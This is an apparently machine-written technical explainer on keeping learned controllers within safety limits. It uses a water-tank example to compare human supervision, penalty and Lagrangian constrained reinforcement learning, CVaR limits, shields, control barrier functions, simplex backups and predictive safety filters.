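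Some failures, such as the overflow in the tank with the late pump, also leave no time to act. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) give the example of fuel injection in a car engine, which is too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers have to set the limits in advance.

### When a supervisor adds safety

Operators watch a reliable controller less closely, so improving it can make the whole system only slightly safer. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

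| Controller fails once in | Share of failures the operator misses | Missed failure once in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 10% | 1,000 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 80% | 1,250 hours |
| 1 million hours | 100% | 1 million hours |

The second controller is ten times as reliable as the first, but the operator misses only a fifth fewer failures. With the third controller, the operator contributes nothing, yet the system is still far safer. Supervision is therefore least dependable for controllers that nearly always work but still fail too often to run unsupervised.

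This suggests three ways to use automation. Engineers can wait to automate a task until the controller is clearly more reliable than a person. They can use a less reliable controller to assist an operator who still does the work and will check the controller because it is often wrong. Or they can divide the task, automating only the parts a machine does almost perfectly and leaving the operator enough of the rest to stay alert and in practice.

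New Zealand's accident insurer planned to divide decisions between software and staff in this way in 2018. The software could accept simple claims but not decline any, and staff decided the rest, so the software could not wrongly refuse anyone. Engineers might similarly let a learned controller reduce the pump rate by itself but require an operator to approve an increase. That would protect against overflow but not against an empty tank, and it works only if the increase can wait for approval.

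It can be hard to show that a controller is better than a person. Where people make frequent mistakes, engineers can compare the two in trials. For flight controls, the required failure rate is too low to confirm by testing, so the decision to do without a human supervisor has to rest on other evidence. Engineers can also add an automatic safety filter in place of a human supervisor, which avoids the problem of boredom.

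### Keeping supervisors alert

Telling people about automation bias does not seem to reduce it. Adding a second operator may not help much either, because people who share a monitoring task tend to put in less effort. Manheim and Homewood argue that another review can catch a lapse, but not a failure that the reviewers lack the understanding to recognise.

Holding people accountable looks more promising. In an experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias among participants who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Later reviewers did not consider this conclusive, and the experiment does not show that accountability prevents complacency over a long shift.

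Supervisors can also practise on planted faults. An operator who sometimes sees a simulated overflow will regard the system as less reliable and watch it more closely. Planted faults would also supply the missing figure for how often operators overlook faults. If an operator misses 20 out of 100, the safety case can include a 20% miss rate, though this will understate the real rate if planted faults are more frequent or more obvious than real ones. Engineers would have to make sure that an operator's response to a planted fault could not disrupt the real plant. The method is plausible, but there is too little evidence to say how well it works.

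Studies of judges and social workers are a weaker guide. Caseworkers in Pennsylvania, for instance, were tempted to adjust their risk estimates to match a computer's score. This resembles automation bias in a control room, but the caseworkers had time to look at each file and might not learn for months whether they had been right. Control-room operators may have only seconds but often see the result at once, so a remedy that works for caseworkers may not work for operators, or the reverse.

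Manheim and Homewood base their recommendations on a literature review rather than new experiments. They recommend that developers document what each supervisor is supposed to detect, the conditions that make this possible and how it could fail, and that they review the arrangement whenever the system's use changes. They give the example of a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over when rain blinds its sensors. If its owner starts using it to transport children, nobody in the car can take over.

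## Limits as penalties during training

Operators miss some unsafe commands and have no time to stop others, so engineers also try to train controllers that rarely give such commands. They can do this by penalizing violations of a limit during training. This works with almost any network and needs no model of the plant, but it discourages violations without ruling them out.

### Choosing the size of a penalty

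The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the controller breaks a limit. For the tank, engineers could subtract an amount c for every minute the level spends above 10. Training then looks for the controller with the highest value of

reward − c × minutes of overflow.

The penalty c sets how much overflow counts against reward, and engineers rarely know the right value in advance. If c is too low, the controller gets more reward by letting the tank overflow, and if it is too high, the controller keeps the tank emptier than necessary.

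Sometimes no value of c works. Suppose engineers accept at most one minute of overflow per run, and training can produce three controllers:

| Controller | Reward | Minutes of overflow | Score if c = 20 | Score if c = 25 | Score if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 2 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Medium | 70 | 1 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Cautious | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The medium controller is the best one that respects the limit, but it never has the highest score. The fast controller scores highest below 25, and the cautious one does above 25. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same for a small problem with a continuous range of solutions, where every penalty they consider leads either to a violation or to a solution far stricter than the limit requires.

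Even when a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take a lot of computation, because each attempt is a full training run. In one of Ramirez and colleagues' examples, the goal was to remove at least half of a network's weights, but not many more, and it took seven training runs to find a penalty that did this. A penalty that works for one task may fail on another, and engineers with several limits have to choose all the penalties together. Engineers who trained controllers for commercial cooling plants also had trouble setting penalties.

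Ramirez and colleagues also object that a penalty hides the requirement. If an engineer raises the permitted overflow from one minute to three, a reviewer can see the change and challenge it. Lowering c from 30 to 20 may have the same effect, but it looks like routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit preferences that have no clear threshold, such as using less energy.

### Stating the limit directly

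Engineers can instead keep the limit as a number. They define a cost, such as one unit for each minute of overflow, and look for the controller π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected total reward per run, J_C is the expected total cost, and d is the limit. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. For the tank, d is 1.

The usual way to solve it is the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty during training. The penalty is now called λ, the Lagrange multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of violating the constraint. The method works as follows:

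1. Set λ to a starting value, usually 0.
2. Let the controller run the plant several times, and average the cost.
3. Update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d)), where η sets how fast it changes.
4. Adjust the controller slightly to increase reward − λ × cost.
5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose η is 2 and the first four batches of runs average 6, 4, 1.5 and 0.5 minutes of overflow. λ rises from 0 to 10, then to 16 and 17, and falls back to 16 after the fourth batch because its average overflow is below the limit. The max keeps λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward the controller for overflowing.

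Engineers still have to choose η, but this is easier than choosing c. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 values for a fixed penalty and the same 20 for η. Fifteen of the η values hit the target, but none of the penalties did. A finer search might have found a penalty that worked.

### Why the price overshoots

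In the example, λ still rose from 16 to 17 when the cost had fallen almost to the limit. λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is falling quickly, so it can end up much higher than necessary and make the controller too cautious. Then λ falls, and the overflows return.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that the update is a form of integral control, which reacts to the accumulated error. Control engineers usually steady such a loop by adding terms for the current error and its rate of change, and Stooke and colleagues do the same for λ. They report better performance and less sensitivity to settings. But *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between this method and an ordinary Lagrangian method on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in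 Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by estimating and compensating for disturbances that affect the cost, though all its experiments are in simulation.

Overshoot also explains why the plain Lagrangian method would fail on the three tank controllers. It would switch to the cautious controller whenever λ rose above 25 and back to the fast one whenever it fell below, without settling on the medium one.

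### Constrained policy optimisation

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced a method, known as CPO, that tries to respect the limit at every update instead of waiting for a price to adjust. It uses data from the current controller to predict how a change would affect reward and cost. Those predictions are reliable only for small changes, so CPO considers only controllers in a trust region, meaning those whose commands differ little from the current ones. If π_k is the current controller, the next one solves

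maximise predicted reward subject to predicted cost ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ,

where D measures how much the two controllers' command probabilities differ on average, and δ is the size of the trust region. If no controller in the region meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which reduces the cost as much as possible and ignores the reward.

The 2017 paper proves a bound on how far an update can exceed the limit. Keeping the full theoretical guarantee would require steps too small to be useful, so the practical version uses approximations and can exceed the limit somewhat.

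Recovery steps can also prevent the controller from learning the task. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives an example with two decisions. The controller can stop at the start, or continue to a second decision between a safe command and an unsafe one. The best controller continues and then takes the safe command. But if a controller begins by choosing at random, the quickest way to reduce its cost is to stop more often. With a limit of zero, CPO never makes the controller more likely to continue, so the controller doesn't learn to collect the reward safely.

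Wagner and colleagues propose requiring each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible reduction in cost and using the remaining freedom to improve the reward. They set this fraction to 75% in their main experiments. They tested the method on *Safety Gymnasium*, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, with the cost limit for the other methods set to zero. In one task, a robot had to reach targets without touching hazards. CPO kept 86% of runs free of violations, but its average reward was −1.5. A Lagrangian method had an average reward of 2.8 with only 47% of runs free of violations, while Wagner and colleagues' method had an average reward of 2.4 with 68% free of violations. None of the methods came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards to the finished controller.

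When the limit is zero, the cost can never be below it, so the Lagrangian method can never lower λ. If λ overshoots, the controller stays too cautious.

### An average of one minute

Even a controller that meets the limit exactly may be unsafe, because the limit applies to an average. If the tank overflows for 100 minutes in one run out of 100 and not at all in the others, the average is one minute per run, so the controller complies. A controller that lets the tank overflow for one minute in every run has the same average, but an operator would probably much prefer it.

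The worse behaviour can even score better on average. Suppose a program tosses a coin before each run to choose between the fast and the cautious controller. Its average reward is 75, higher than the medium controller's 70, and its average overflow of one minute complies with the limit, but half of its runs overflow for two minutes.

Rare failures also make the Lagrangian update unreliable. If one run in 100 overflows for 100 minutes and each batch has 20 runs, about 82% of batches contain no overflow. λ falls after each of those batches, as though the controller were too cautious. The other batches average at least five minutes of overflow per run, and λ jumps after each of them.

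Averages suit quantities that add up, such as energy use or wear. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that grid operators may let some voltages and line loads briefly go outside their limits, but that most limits must hold at every instant. The review classes penalties and Lagrangian methods as methods that encourage compliance without guaranteeing it.

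### Limiting the worst runs

One alternative is to limit how often bad runs occur. Engineers might require that at least 99% of runs overflow for no more than one minute. The controller with 99 clean runs still passes, because this rule doesn't limit how bad the remaining run can be.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, accounts for severity by averaging the cost over only the worst runs. In the example, the worst 5% of 100 runs are the 100-minute overflow and four clean runs, so the CVaR is 100/5 = 20 minutes. This controller would exceed a CVaR limit of one minute. *TRC* (2023) combines a CVaR limit with a trust region like CPO's.

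*Saute RL* takes another approach and gives the controller its remaining safety budget as an extra measurement. A tank controller that has already used its one minute of overflow would see a budget of zero and could learn to act more cautiously. The paper compared several methods on a simulated car that had to reach targets while avoiding hazards:

| Method | Average cost | Cost exceeded in about 10% of runs | Cost exceeded in about 1% of runs |
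|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| Lagrangian with CVaR | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Remaining budget (Sauté) | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

CPO's cost averages about 17, but some runs exceed 70. Limiting the CVaR removed most of the violations, but the result still looks much like the tank example, with an average near 1 and a few very bad runs.

CVaR is an average over the worst runs, so a controller can meet a CVaR limit and still cause a rare disaster. If one run in 10,000 overflows for 100 minutes, the worst 1% is that run and 99 with no overflow, which average one minute. Estimating the tail also takes many runs, since the worst 1% of 100 runs is a single run. For a limit that must never be broken, engineers need a safety filter or a network whose structure makes a violation impossible.

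### Results on a current benchmark

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven safe-learning methods and ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained each controller for 500 million steps and repeated the training ten times. They counted a method as safe on a task if its average cost per run was below 25. The third column below gives the number of tasks on which each method earned the highest reward among the methods that were safe on that task.

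| Method | Tasks within the limit, out of 24 | Tasks with the best safe reward | Highest average cost on any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with no limit | 3 | 2 | 1,245 |
| Fixed penalty | 12 | 1 | 418 |
| Lagrangian | 23 | 2 | 25.3 |
| Lagrangian with PID terms | 19 | 1 | 26.5 |
| Remaining budget (Sauté) | 6 | 1 | 481 |
| P3O, which raises the penalty after violations | 17 | 8 | 29.0 |
| FOCOPS, a trust-region method | 20 | 6 | 32.5 |
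| CRPO, which alternates between reward and cost | 14 | 3 | 36.3 |

It is hard to choose one fixed penalty that suits every task. With the same penalty on every task, the average cost ranged from 0.4, where the controller could have taken more risk, to 418, almost 17 times the limit. The methods that adjust the penalty to the cost came much closer to the limit. All five of the PID version's failures were within 1.5 of the limit, so although it met the limit less often than the plain Lagrangian method, it wasn't necessarily much less safe.

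The remaining-budget method did far worse here than in its own paper. Tomilin and colleagues found it very sensitive to the discount on the budget. In a task where a simple robot had to reach targets, raising the discount from 0.95 to 0.999 reduced the average cost from 99.8 to 0.2, but also reduced the reward from 36.9 to −0.6.

The reward lost by complying varies just as much. At the easiest level of the same task, PPO without a limit earned a reward of 36.6 at a cost of 100.4, while the Lagrangian controller earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. At the hardest level, the Lagrangian controller earned only 7.0, compared with PPO's 25.7. P3O complied and earned 56.0, so that loss was avoidable. The count of safe tasks also includes controllers that do almost nothing useful. In the hardest version of a task where a six-legged robot must walk on some of its legs, five methods complied but earned a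 reward of 0.1 or less.

The ranking also depends on ordinary training settings. In a block-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues reduced a setting that limits the size of PPO's updates. The rewards of three methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, overtaking FOCOPS, while their costs stayed close to the limit. One table of rewards is therefore not enough to choose a method.

When Tomilin and colleagues varied the limit for the Lagrangian method, lowering it from 25 to 15 reduced the controllers' reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

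The Lagrangian method may comply less often on other kinds of task. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of industrial planning problems, found that one Lagrangian method often gave good results but met the limits relatively rarely. No method in the benchmark was best for both reward and compliance.

### Breaking the limit in order to learn it

A controller that meets the limit at the end of training may have broken it many times before then. Without a model of the plant, it learns to avoid overflows by causing them and receiving the penalty. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that, with the Lagrangian method, the controller may violate the limit while it learns if λ starts too low, and may learn too slowly if λ starts too high.

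Tomilin and colleagues measured how far four of their methods exceeded the limit over all of training at the easiest level. In a task where a humanoid robot must obey a speed limit, all four methods complied at the end of training, but three had exceeded the limit earlier. P3O's average excess on this task was larger than the permitted cost. In two navigation tasks, every method noticeably exceeded the limit during training. In every task where the PID version or the plain Lagrangian method exceeded the limit, the PID version did so by less, which supports Stooke and colleagues' claim that it reduces overshoot.

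This matters little if training takes place in simulation, as Wagner and colleagues assume. For training on real equipment, an average over the finished controller's runs is the wrong measure, because the first long overflow during training may already cause damage. Su and colleagues found that researchers rarely train on real power systems, and that most exceptions involve low-risk uses such as managing energy in buildings.

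### Changing the strength of a rule after training

Engineers who train a controller with a fixed penalty normally have to retrain it if they later want it to follow a rule more strictly. *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* (Seo, Arık and colleagues, 2021) introduces DeepCtrl, a network that avoids this retraining by including a setting, α, that engineers can change after training. The network relies on what it learned from the data when α is 0 and on what it learned from the rule when α is 1, and engineers can choose any value in between.

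The network has two encoders, which are smaller networks that each turn the same input into a list of numbers. One encoder learns mainly from the data and the other mainly from the rule. The network multiplies the rule encoder's list by α and the data encoder's list by 1 − α, joins the two lists, and computes its output from the result. Training minimises

α × (rule violation) + ρ(1 − α) × (prediction error),

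where ρ puts the two quantities on a similar scale. The training program keeps drawing new random values of α, most of them close to 0 or 1, so the network learns to work at any setting.

Seo and colleagues tested DeepCtrl on a simulated double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another. The network had to predict the pendulum's state a tenth of a second later. Friction constantly drains energy from the pendulum, so the rule was that the predicted energy must not exceed the current energy.

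The target was for more than 90% of predictions on a validation set to obey this rule, which required α to be above 0.6. On separate test data, only 80.2% obeyed it, compared with 71.6% for a network with a fixed penalty tuned to the same target. DeepCtrl did better without retraining, but about one in five of its predictions still broke a law of physics. Stricter settings also reduced accuracy. On the validation data, predictions were most accurate at α = 0.2, where only about 60% obeyed the rule.

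DeepCtrl can also learn rules about how the output should change with the input. One of Seo and colleagues' examples is that higher blood pressure should raise a patient's predicted risk of heart disease. The training program changes the input slightly and penalises the network if the output moves the wrong way. A similar rule for the tank would be that a higher level never leads to a higher pump rate.

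None of these experiments involved control, where a small change in α could take the plant into states that nobody had tested. Engineers also can't interpret a setting of 0.6 until they have measured how often the network obeys the rule at that setting.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings a similar adjustable setting to control. In-context reinforcement learning uses a trained model that adapts from a record of its recent runs without changing its weights. One version in the paper applies a Lagrangian multiplier to such a model and updates the multiplier from run to run, up to a cap. The cap is the highest value tested before the reward fell to 75% or less of its unrestricted level. If a task needs a higher multiplier to meet its limit, the cap protects the reward but the controller exceeds the limit.

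## Safety filters and backup controllers that override the learner

A controller trained with penalties can still send a command that floods the tank, but a safety filter can catch that command first. At every step the learned controller (the learner) proposes a command, and the filter, a small separate program, passes it on, changes it or replaces it. Aerospace researchers call this run time assurance.

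### Why the proof can leave out the learner

Engineers can prove such a system safe without analysing the network. They choose a control-invariant set of plant states, meaning that from every state in the set, some command keeps the plant in the set for one more step. They then need to show only that the filter always sends such a command, whatever command it receives. A plant that starts in the set therefore stays in it.

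The proof holds for any command the learner issues, so it covers an untrained, retrained or faulty network. For the tank, the filter can be one line of code that caps the pump rate at 12 − x. If engineers later want a maximum level of 9, they change the 12 to 11 and redo a short proof, without retraining the network.

The proof needs a model of the plant. The model can be much simpler than the plant, but it must allow for everything the plant might do that affects safety. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls such a model conformant. Likewise, the filter's check may reject a safe command, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

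### Shields computed from a specification

A shield is a filter that a program computes from a specification in temporal logic. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use a water tank of their own as an example. It holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. One part of the specification reads

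G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close),

where G means "always" and each X means "one step later". If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that.

The program treats the problem as a game in which the shield chooses the valve setting and an opponent chooses any flow that the model allows. It starts with all the states that satisfy the specification and removes every state in which the opponent can cause a violation whatever the shield does. Some of the remaining states may now lead only to removed ones, so the program repeats the step until it has no more states to remove. The remaining states form a control-invariant set, and the shield permits only commands that keep the system in that set.

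For this tank the game has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while nothing drains, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank to 100. The specification does not contain the 93-litre limit, but an engineer can check it by hand.

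A shield can give the learner a list of permitted commands, or it can correct the learner's choice afterwards. Correction also works on a finished controller that was built without the shield. In Alshiekh and colleagues' simulated driving task, an unshielded learner was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. In a submarine video game, the shield prevented all violations without changing the learner's performance. On the water tank, shielded and unshielded learners both found the best controller, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

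These are small problems, and Krasowski and colleagues note that the time needed to build such a shield grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, which restricts the method to plants that engineers can describe with few states.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function measures how far the plant is from a limit, and the filter restricts how fast that distance may shrink. The function plays the same role in choosing commands as a barrier certificate does in a proof, but its sign is reversed so that safe states have positive values.

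For the tank with a maximum level of 10, let h = 10 − x. The filter requires

h_next ≥ 0.5h,

so the level may cover at most half the remaining distance to the limit in one step. Since the next level is x + u − 2, h_next is 12 − x − u, and the rule becomes u ≤ 7 − 0.5x. Suppose the learner always requests a pump rate of 5.

| Level now | Next level without the filter | Highest rate allowed | Next level with the filter |
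|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| 9 | 12 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 13 | 2 | 10 |

The filter passes the request at level 4 and reduces it to 3 at level 8. It also reduces the request at level 6, although a rate of 5 would have been safe. The factor of 0.5 sets how cautious the filter is. With a factor of 0, the filter would apply only the bare limit of 12 − x, and with a factor of 1 it would never let the level rise.

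When there are several commands to set at once, the filter looks for the permitted combination closest to the learner's request. This takes little computation because the rule concerns only the next step. However, Schoellig and colleagues note that h is generally hard to construct for nonlinear plants and usually certifies only some of the safe states. Engineers can instead use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to compute the largest safe set on a grid, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) puts the practical maximum at six.

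### Filters that keep a plan in reserve

The rule for h = 10 − x fails for the tank with the late pump. A predictive safety filter copes with such delays by planning several steps ahead. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, presented one as a way to make a plant with limits safe for any reinforcement learning algorithm. At each step the filter does the following:

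1. It searches for a sequence of commands whose first command is as close as possible to the learner's.
2. It accepts only sequences that respect every limit and end in a terminal set, a small region where a simple controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely.
3. It sends the first command and keeps the rest of the sequence in reserve.

Suppose the tank is at level 8, a pump rate of 3 is already on its way, and the learner requests 5. The level will next rise to 9 whatever the filter does. A rate of 5 would then raise it to 12, while a rate of 3 would raise it to 10, after which the filter can shut the pump and let the level fall. The filter therefore sends 3 and stores "shut the pump" as its backup action.

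Engineers don't have to compute the whole safe set in advance, because the planning extends safety well beyond the terminal set, but the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. A simpler version, model predictive shielding, simulates one fixed backup controller from the state that the proposed command would lead to. If the backup could not keep the plant safe from that state, it takes over immediately.

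### Switching to a trusted controller

The simplex architecture consists of a learner, a backup controller that engineers trust, and a switch between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating controllers while the system was running. The learner needs no safety guarantee of its own because, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains, the backup and the switch are responsible for safety, and the learner for performance.

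The switch has to act while the backup can still recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule, which takes the states from which the backup can keep the plant safe and subtracts a margin for the farthest the plant can move in one step. For the tank, the controller u = 10 − x can recover from any level up to 10. The level can rise by at most 3 per step, so the switch would hand over control above level 7. This rule is simple to check but crude, because at level 7.5 it would override the learner even if the learner's next action were to shut the pump.

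It also shows how a learner can lose control permanently. The backup brings the level to 8 and holds it there, which is above the threshold for handing control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that in the traditional design the backup keeps control permanently after a switch. Their version returns control to the learner when it is safe, and retrains the learner while the plant runs so that it makes fewer unsafe proposals. They tried it on a rover among obstacles and an artificial pancreas.

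Sudden handovers can also jolt the plant. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes sending a weighted average of the two commands instead of switching between them. The average still needs its own safety check. For example, when the tank is at level 9, the learner might request 5 and the backup 1. Equal weights give 3, which is safe, but giving the learner three quarters of the weight gives 4, which makes the tank overflow.

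Many plants already have a conventional controller that could serve as the backup. In *When RL and Control meet*, Nowé (2025) describes a project from 2009 to 2013 in which a PID controller, the standard industrial type, provided the learner's initial behaviour and could overrule its potentially unsafe commands while it improved.

### What filtering does to performance

A learner trained without its safety filter may keep proposing commands that the filter overrides. The command then jumps back and forth, which engineers call chattering. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured this effect in *Safety Filtering While Training*, using a simulated drone that had to follow a figure of eight. They set the position limits slightly inside the path, so the drone could not follow it exactly without breaking them. The maximum score was 250.

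Some controllers trained without the predictive filter, with or without a penalty for breaking limits. Others trained with the filter and a penalty proportional to the square of each correction it made. The table gives average scores and, in the last column, the share of training steps that broke a limit.

| Filter during training | Penalty weight | Score with filter | Score without filter | Violations in training |
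|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| No | 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Yes | 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.23% |
| Yes | 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Yes | 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |
| Yes | 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, none of the finished controllers broke a limit. With it off, all of them did.

Adding the filter to the first controller reduced its score by 10%, although part of the original score came from flying where it shouldn't. Training with the filter recovered more than half of the loss. But a well-chosen penalty recovered almost as much, and the best filtered controller scored only 2% higher than the best penalised one. The filter helped much more during training, when it prevented nearly all violations. The few others occurred because the researchers had let the filter exceed limits slightly when it could find no other solution.

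Each training step took about five times as long with the filter, but the fastest unfiltered version needed 1.8 times as many steps to pass a score of 200 as the fastest filtered one. Some of this gain came from starting every training run in a state that the filter had certified as safe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that this sped up learning considerably even without filtering.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce published results on safe learning and found that some studies had given only the safe method easier starting states or better-tuned settings. When they corrected for this, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

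The controllers trained in simulation and then flew a real drone with the filter on. The best controller trained with the filter scored 316 out of 375. Controllers trained without it scored 264 with no penalty and 312 with one.

### Why a perfect filter costs nothing

Oh and colleagues proved that, in principle, a filter need not reduce the performance a learner can reach. Their perfect filter changes only unsafe commands, replacing each with a safe one. The best safe controller therefore behaves the same with or without the filter, and no filtered controller can outperform it, because every filtered controller is also safe. The learner can treat the plant and filter together as an ordinary plant, so a training method that would find the best controller for an ordinary plant will also find it here.

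The result applies when training and service use the same filter, and it concerns the best controller that training could eventually reach. It doesn't cover how long reaching that controller takes or how good an imperfect filter is.

Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car, on tasks with more than 40 measurements and no equations for the plant. One used a trained network to judge whether the current state was safe. Training with this filter led to fewer violations than training without one, but some still occurred. The other filter simulated the proposed command followed by a backup controller, and checked that the car could still reach a known safe state, such as standing still. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. This second filter seems to have used the task's own simulator for its predictions. If so, its model had no errors, which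 wouldn't be true on a real car.

Controllers trained with either filter scored at least as well as those trained without one. The simulating filter helped most when the car earned rewards for driving fast near a wall, where an unfiltered learner wasted many attempts on crashes. When the car only had to reach a goal past some pillars, there were fewer crashes to prevent and learning sped up less.

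### A learner that relies on being corrected

The drone controller with the smallest correction penalty scored 213 with its safety filter and 11 without it. The controller had learned to fly with the filter on and could hardly fly without it.

Hamilton and colleagues looked for this dependence in 880 learners, with ten training runs for each combination of method and task. The table shows how often spacecraft controllers docked successfully after training with PPO and a filter that switches to a backup controller.

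| Docking task | Penalty when the filter intervened | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Penalising interventions made controllers less likely to depend on the filter, but some still did. Dependence varied between training runs that differed only in their random numbers, so engineers can't tell from the method alone whether a particular controller depends on its filter. They have to run it in simulation with the filter off.

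A controller may perform well without its safety filter and still be unsafe. With a penalty weight of 10, the drone scored 211 with or without the filter, but it broke limits when the filter was off. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise keeping the filter in place. If the filter could fail, the safety case has to cover that failure, which is much worse when the learner depends on the filter.

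When the filter changes a command, engineers can train the learner on either the command it requested or the one the plant received. Hamilton and colleagues found that training on the corrected command usually stopped PPO from improving. In one set of two-dimensional docking tests, controllers trained this way never succeeded. Krasowski and colleagues explain that methods such as PPO learn from their own current choices, which do not include the corrected command.

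The kind of correction also affects learning. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests on a pendulum and a drone, replacing unsafe commands outright worked better on average than changing them to the nearest safe command. Hamilton and colleagues likewise found that switching to a backup produced better learners than barrier-based corrections. They suggest that the learner can explore more because a switch doesn't intervene until the last moment.

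The two groups that tested whether rewards can replace the filter reached different conclusions. Hamilton and colleagues evaluated controllers mainly with the filter off, and concluded that a good reward mattered more than safe exploration. *Learning When to Act* (2026) studied controllers that also choose how long to wait before the next command. Removing the filter made them act 1.27 to 1.84 times as often, and a reward based on a Lyapunov function could not compensate for the removal. A reward may be enough to teach good behaviour, but only the filter enforces a limit after training.

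### When the model is wrong

The barrier rule also fails if the outlet clogs. If only 1 unit drains per step and the learner always requests 5, the level rises from 8 to 10, then to 11, and continues towards 12.

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield would handle a blocked outlet, because its model allows an outflow of zero, but not a valve that lets in 3 litres per second, which the model excludes. The program that computes the shield counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the shield, so the guarantee no longer holds once the plant does something the model excludes.

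As with proofs, the usual remedy is to require safety for a range of plants, which a filter does by adding a bounded error to its model. Choosing the bound is difficult. For the real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured prediction errors of up to 0.127, but they set the bound at 0.052, the average plus three standard deviations, because there were many outliers. The filter's guarantee therefore did not cover the largest errors they had measured. Engineers can also estimate the bound from data as the plant runs, but the guarantee then depends on that estimate.

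A safety filter, like a proof, covers only what its specification states. In *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, Lukina (2023) suggests that the monitor should adapt when people inspect a failure and revise the specification.

### When no permitted command is left

An unexpected disturbance can put the plant in a state where every command breaks a limit. Suppose a burst pipe raises the tank to level 13. Even with the pump off, the next level will be 11, so a predictive filter that requires a level of 10 or less has no solution and cannot send a command. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail.

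Krasowski and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to carry out the rest of the last successful plan until the filter finds a new one. This works if the search failed for a harmless reason and the old plan is still valid, but the plan may no longer be valid after a burst pipe.

Engineers can instead let the filter exceed the limit, with a heavy penalty for doing so. The filter then chooses the command with the smallest violation, which for the tank means shutting the pump and letting the level fall to 11 and then 9. Schoellig and colleagues note that for convex problems, a large enough penalty ensures that the filter breaks a limit only when this is unavoidable. Wabersich and Zeilinger add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution and steers the plant back to states where the original filter works. They demonstrated it on numerical examples.

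### Filters that are too cautious

Every allowance for error makes the filter stricter. To keep the tank safe even when the outlet is completely blocked, engineers have to assume that nothing drains, and the barrier rule becomes u ≤ 5 − 0.5x. At level 8 the filter then allows a pump rate of only 1. If the outlet is clear, 2 units drain and the level falls. Under this rule the highest level the tank can hold is 6, which is below the target of 8.

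Some of that caution is unnecessary. With a factor of 0 instead of 0.5, the rule is u ≤ 10 − x, which allows a rate of 2 at level 8, exactly what the learner needs to hold the tank there. If the outlet then becomes blocked, the level rises to 10 and the filter shuts off the pump, so the tank is still safe.

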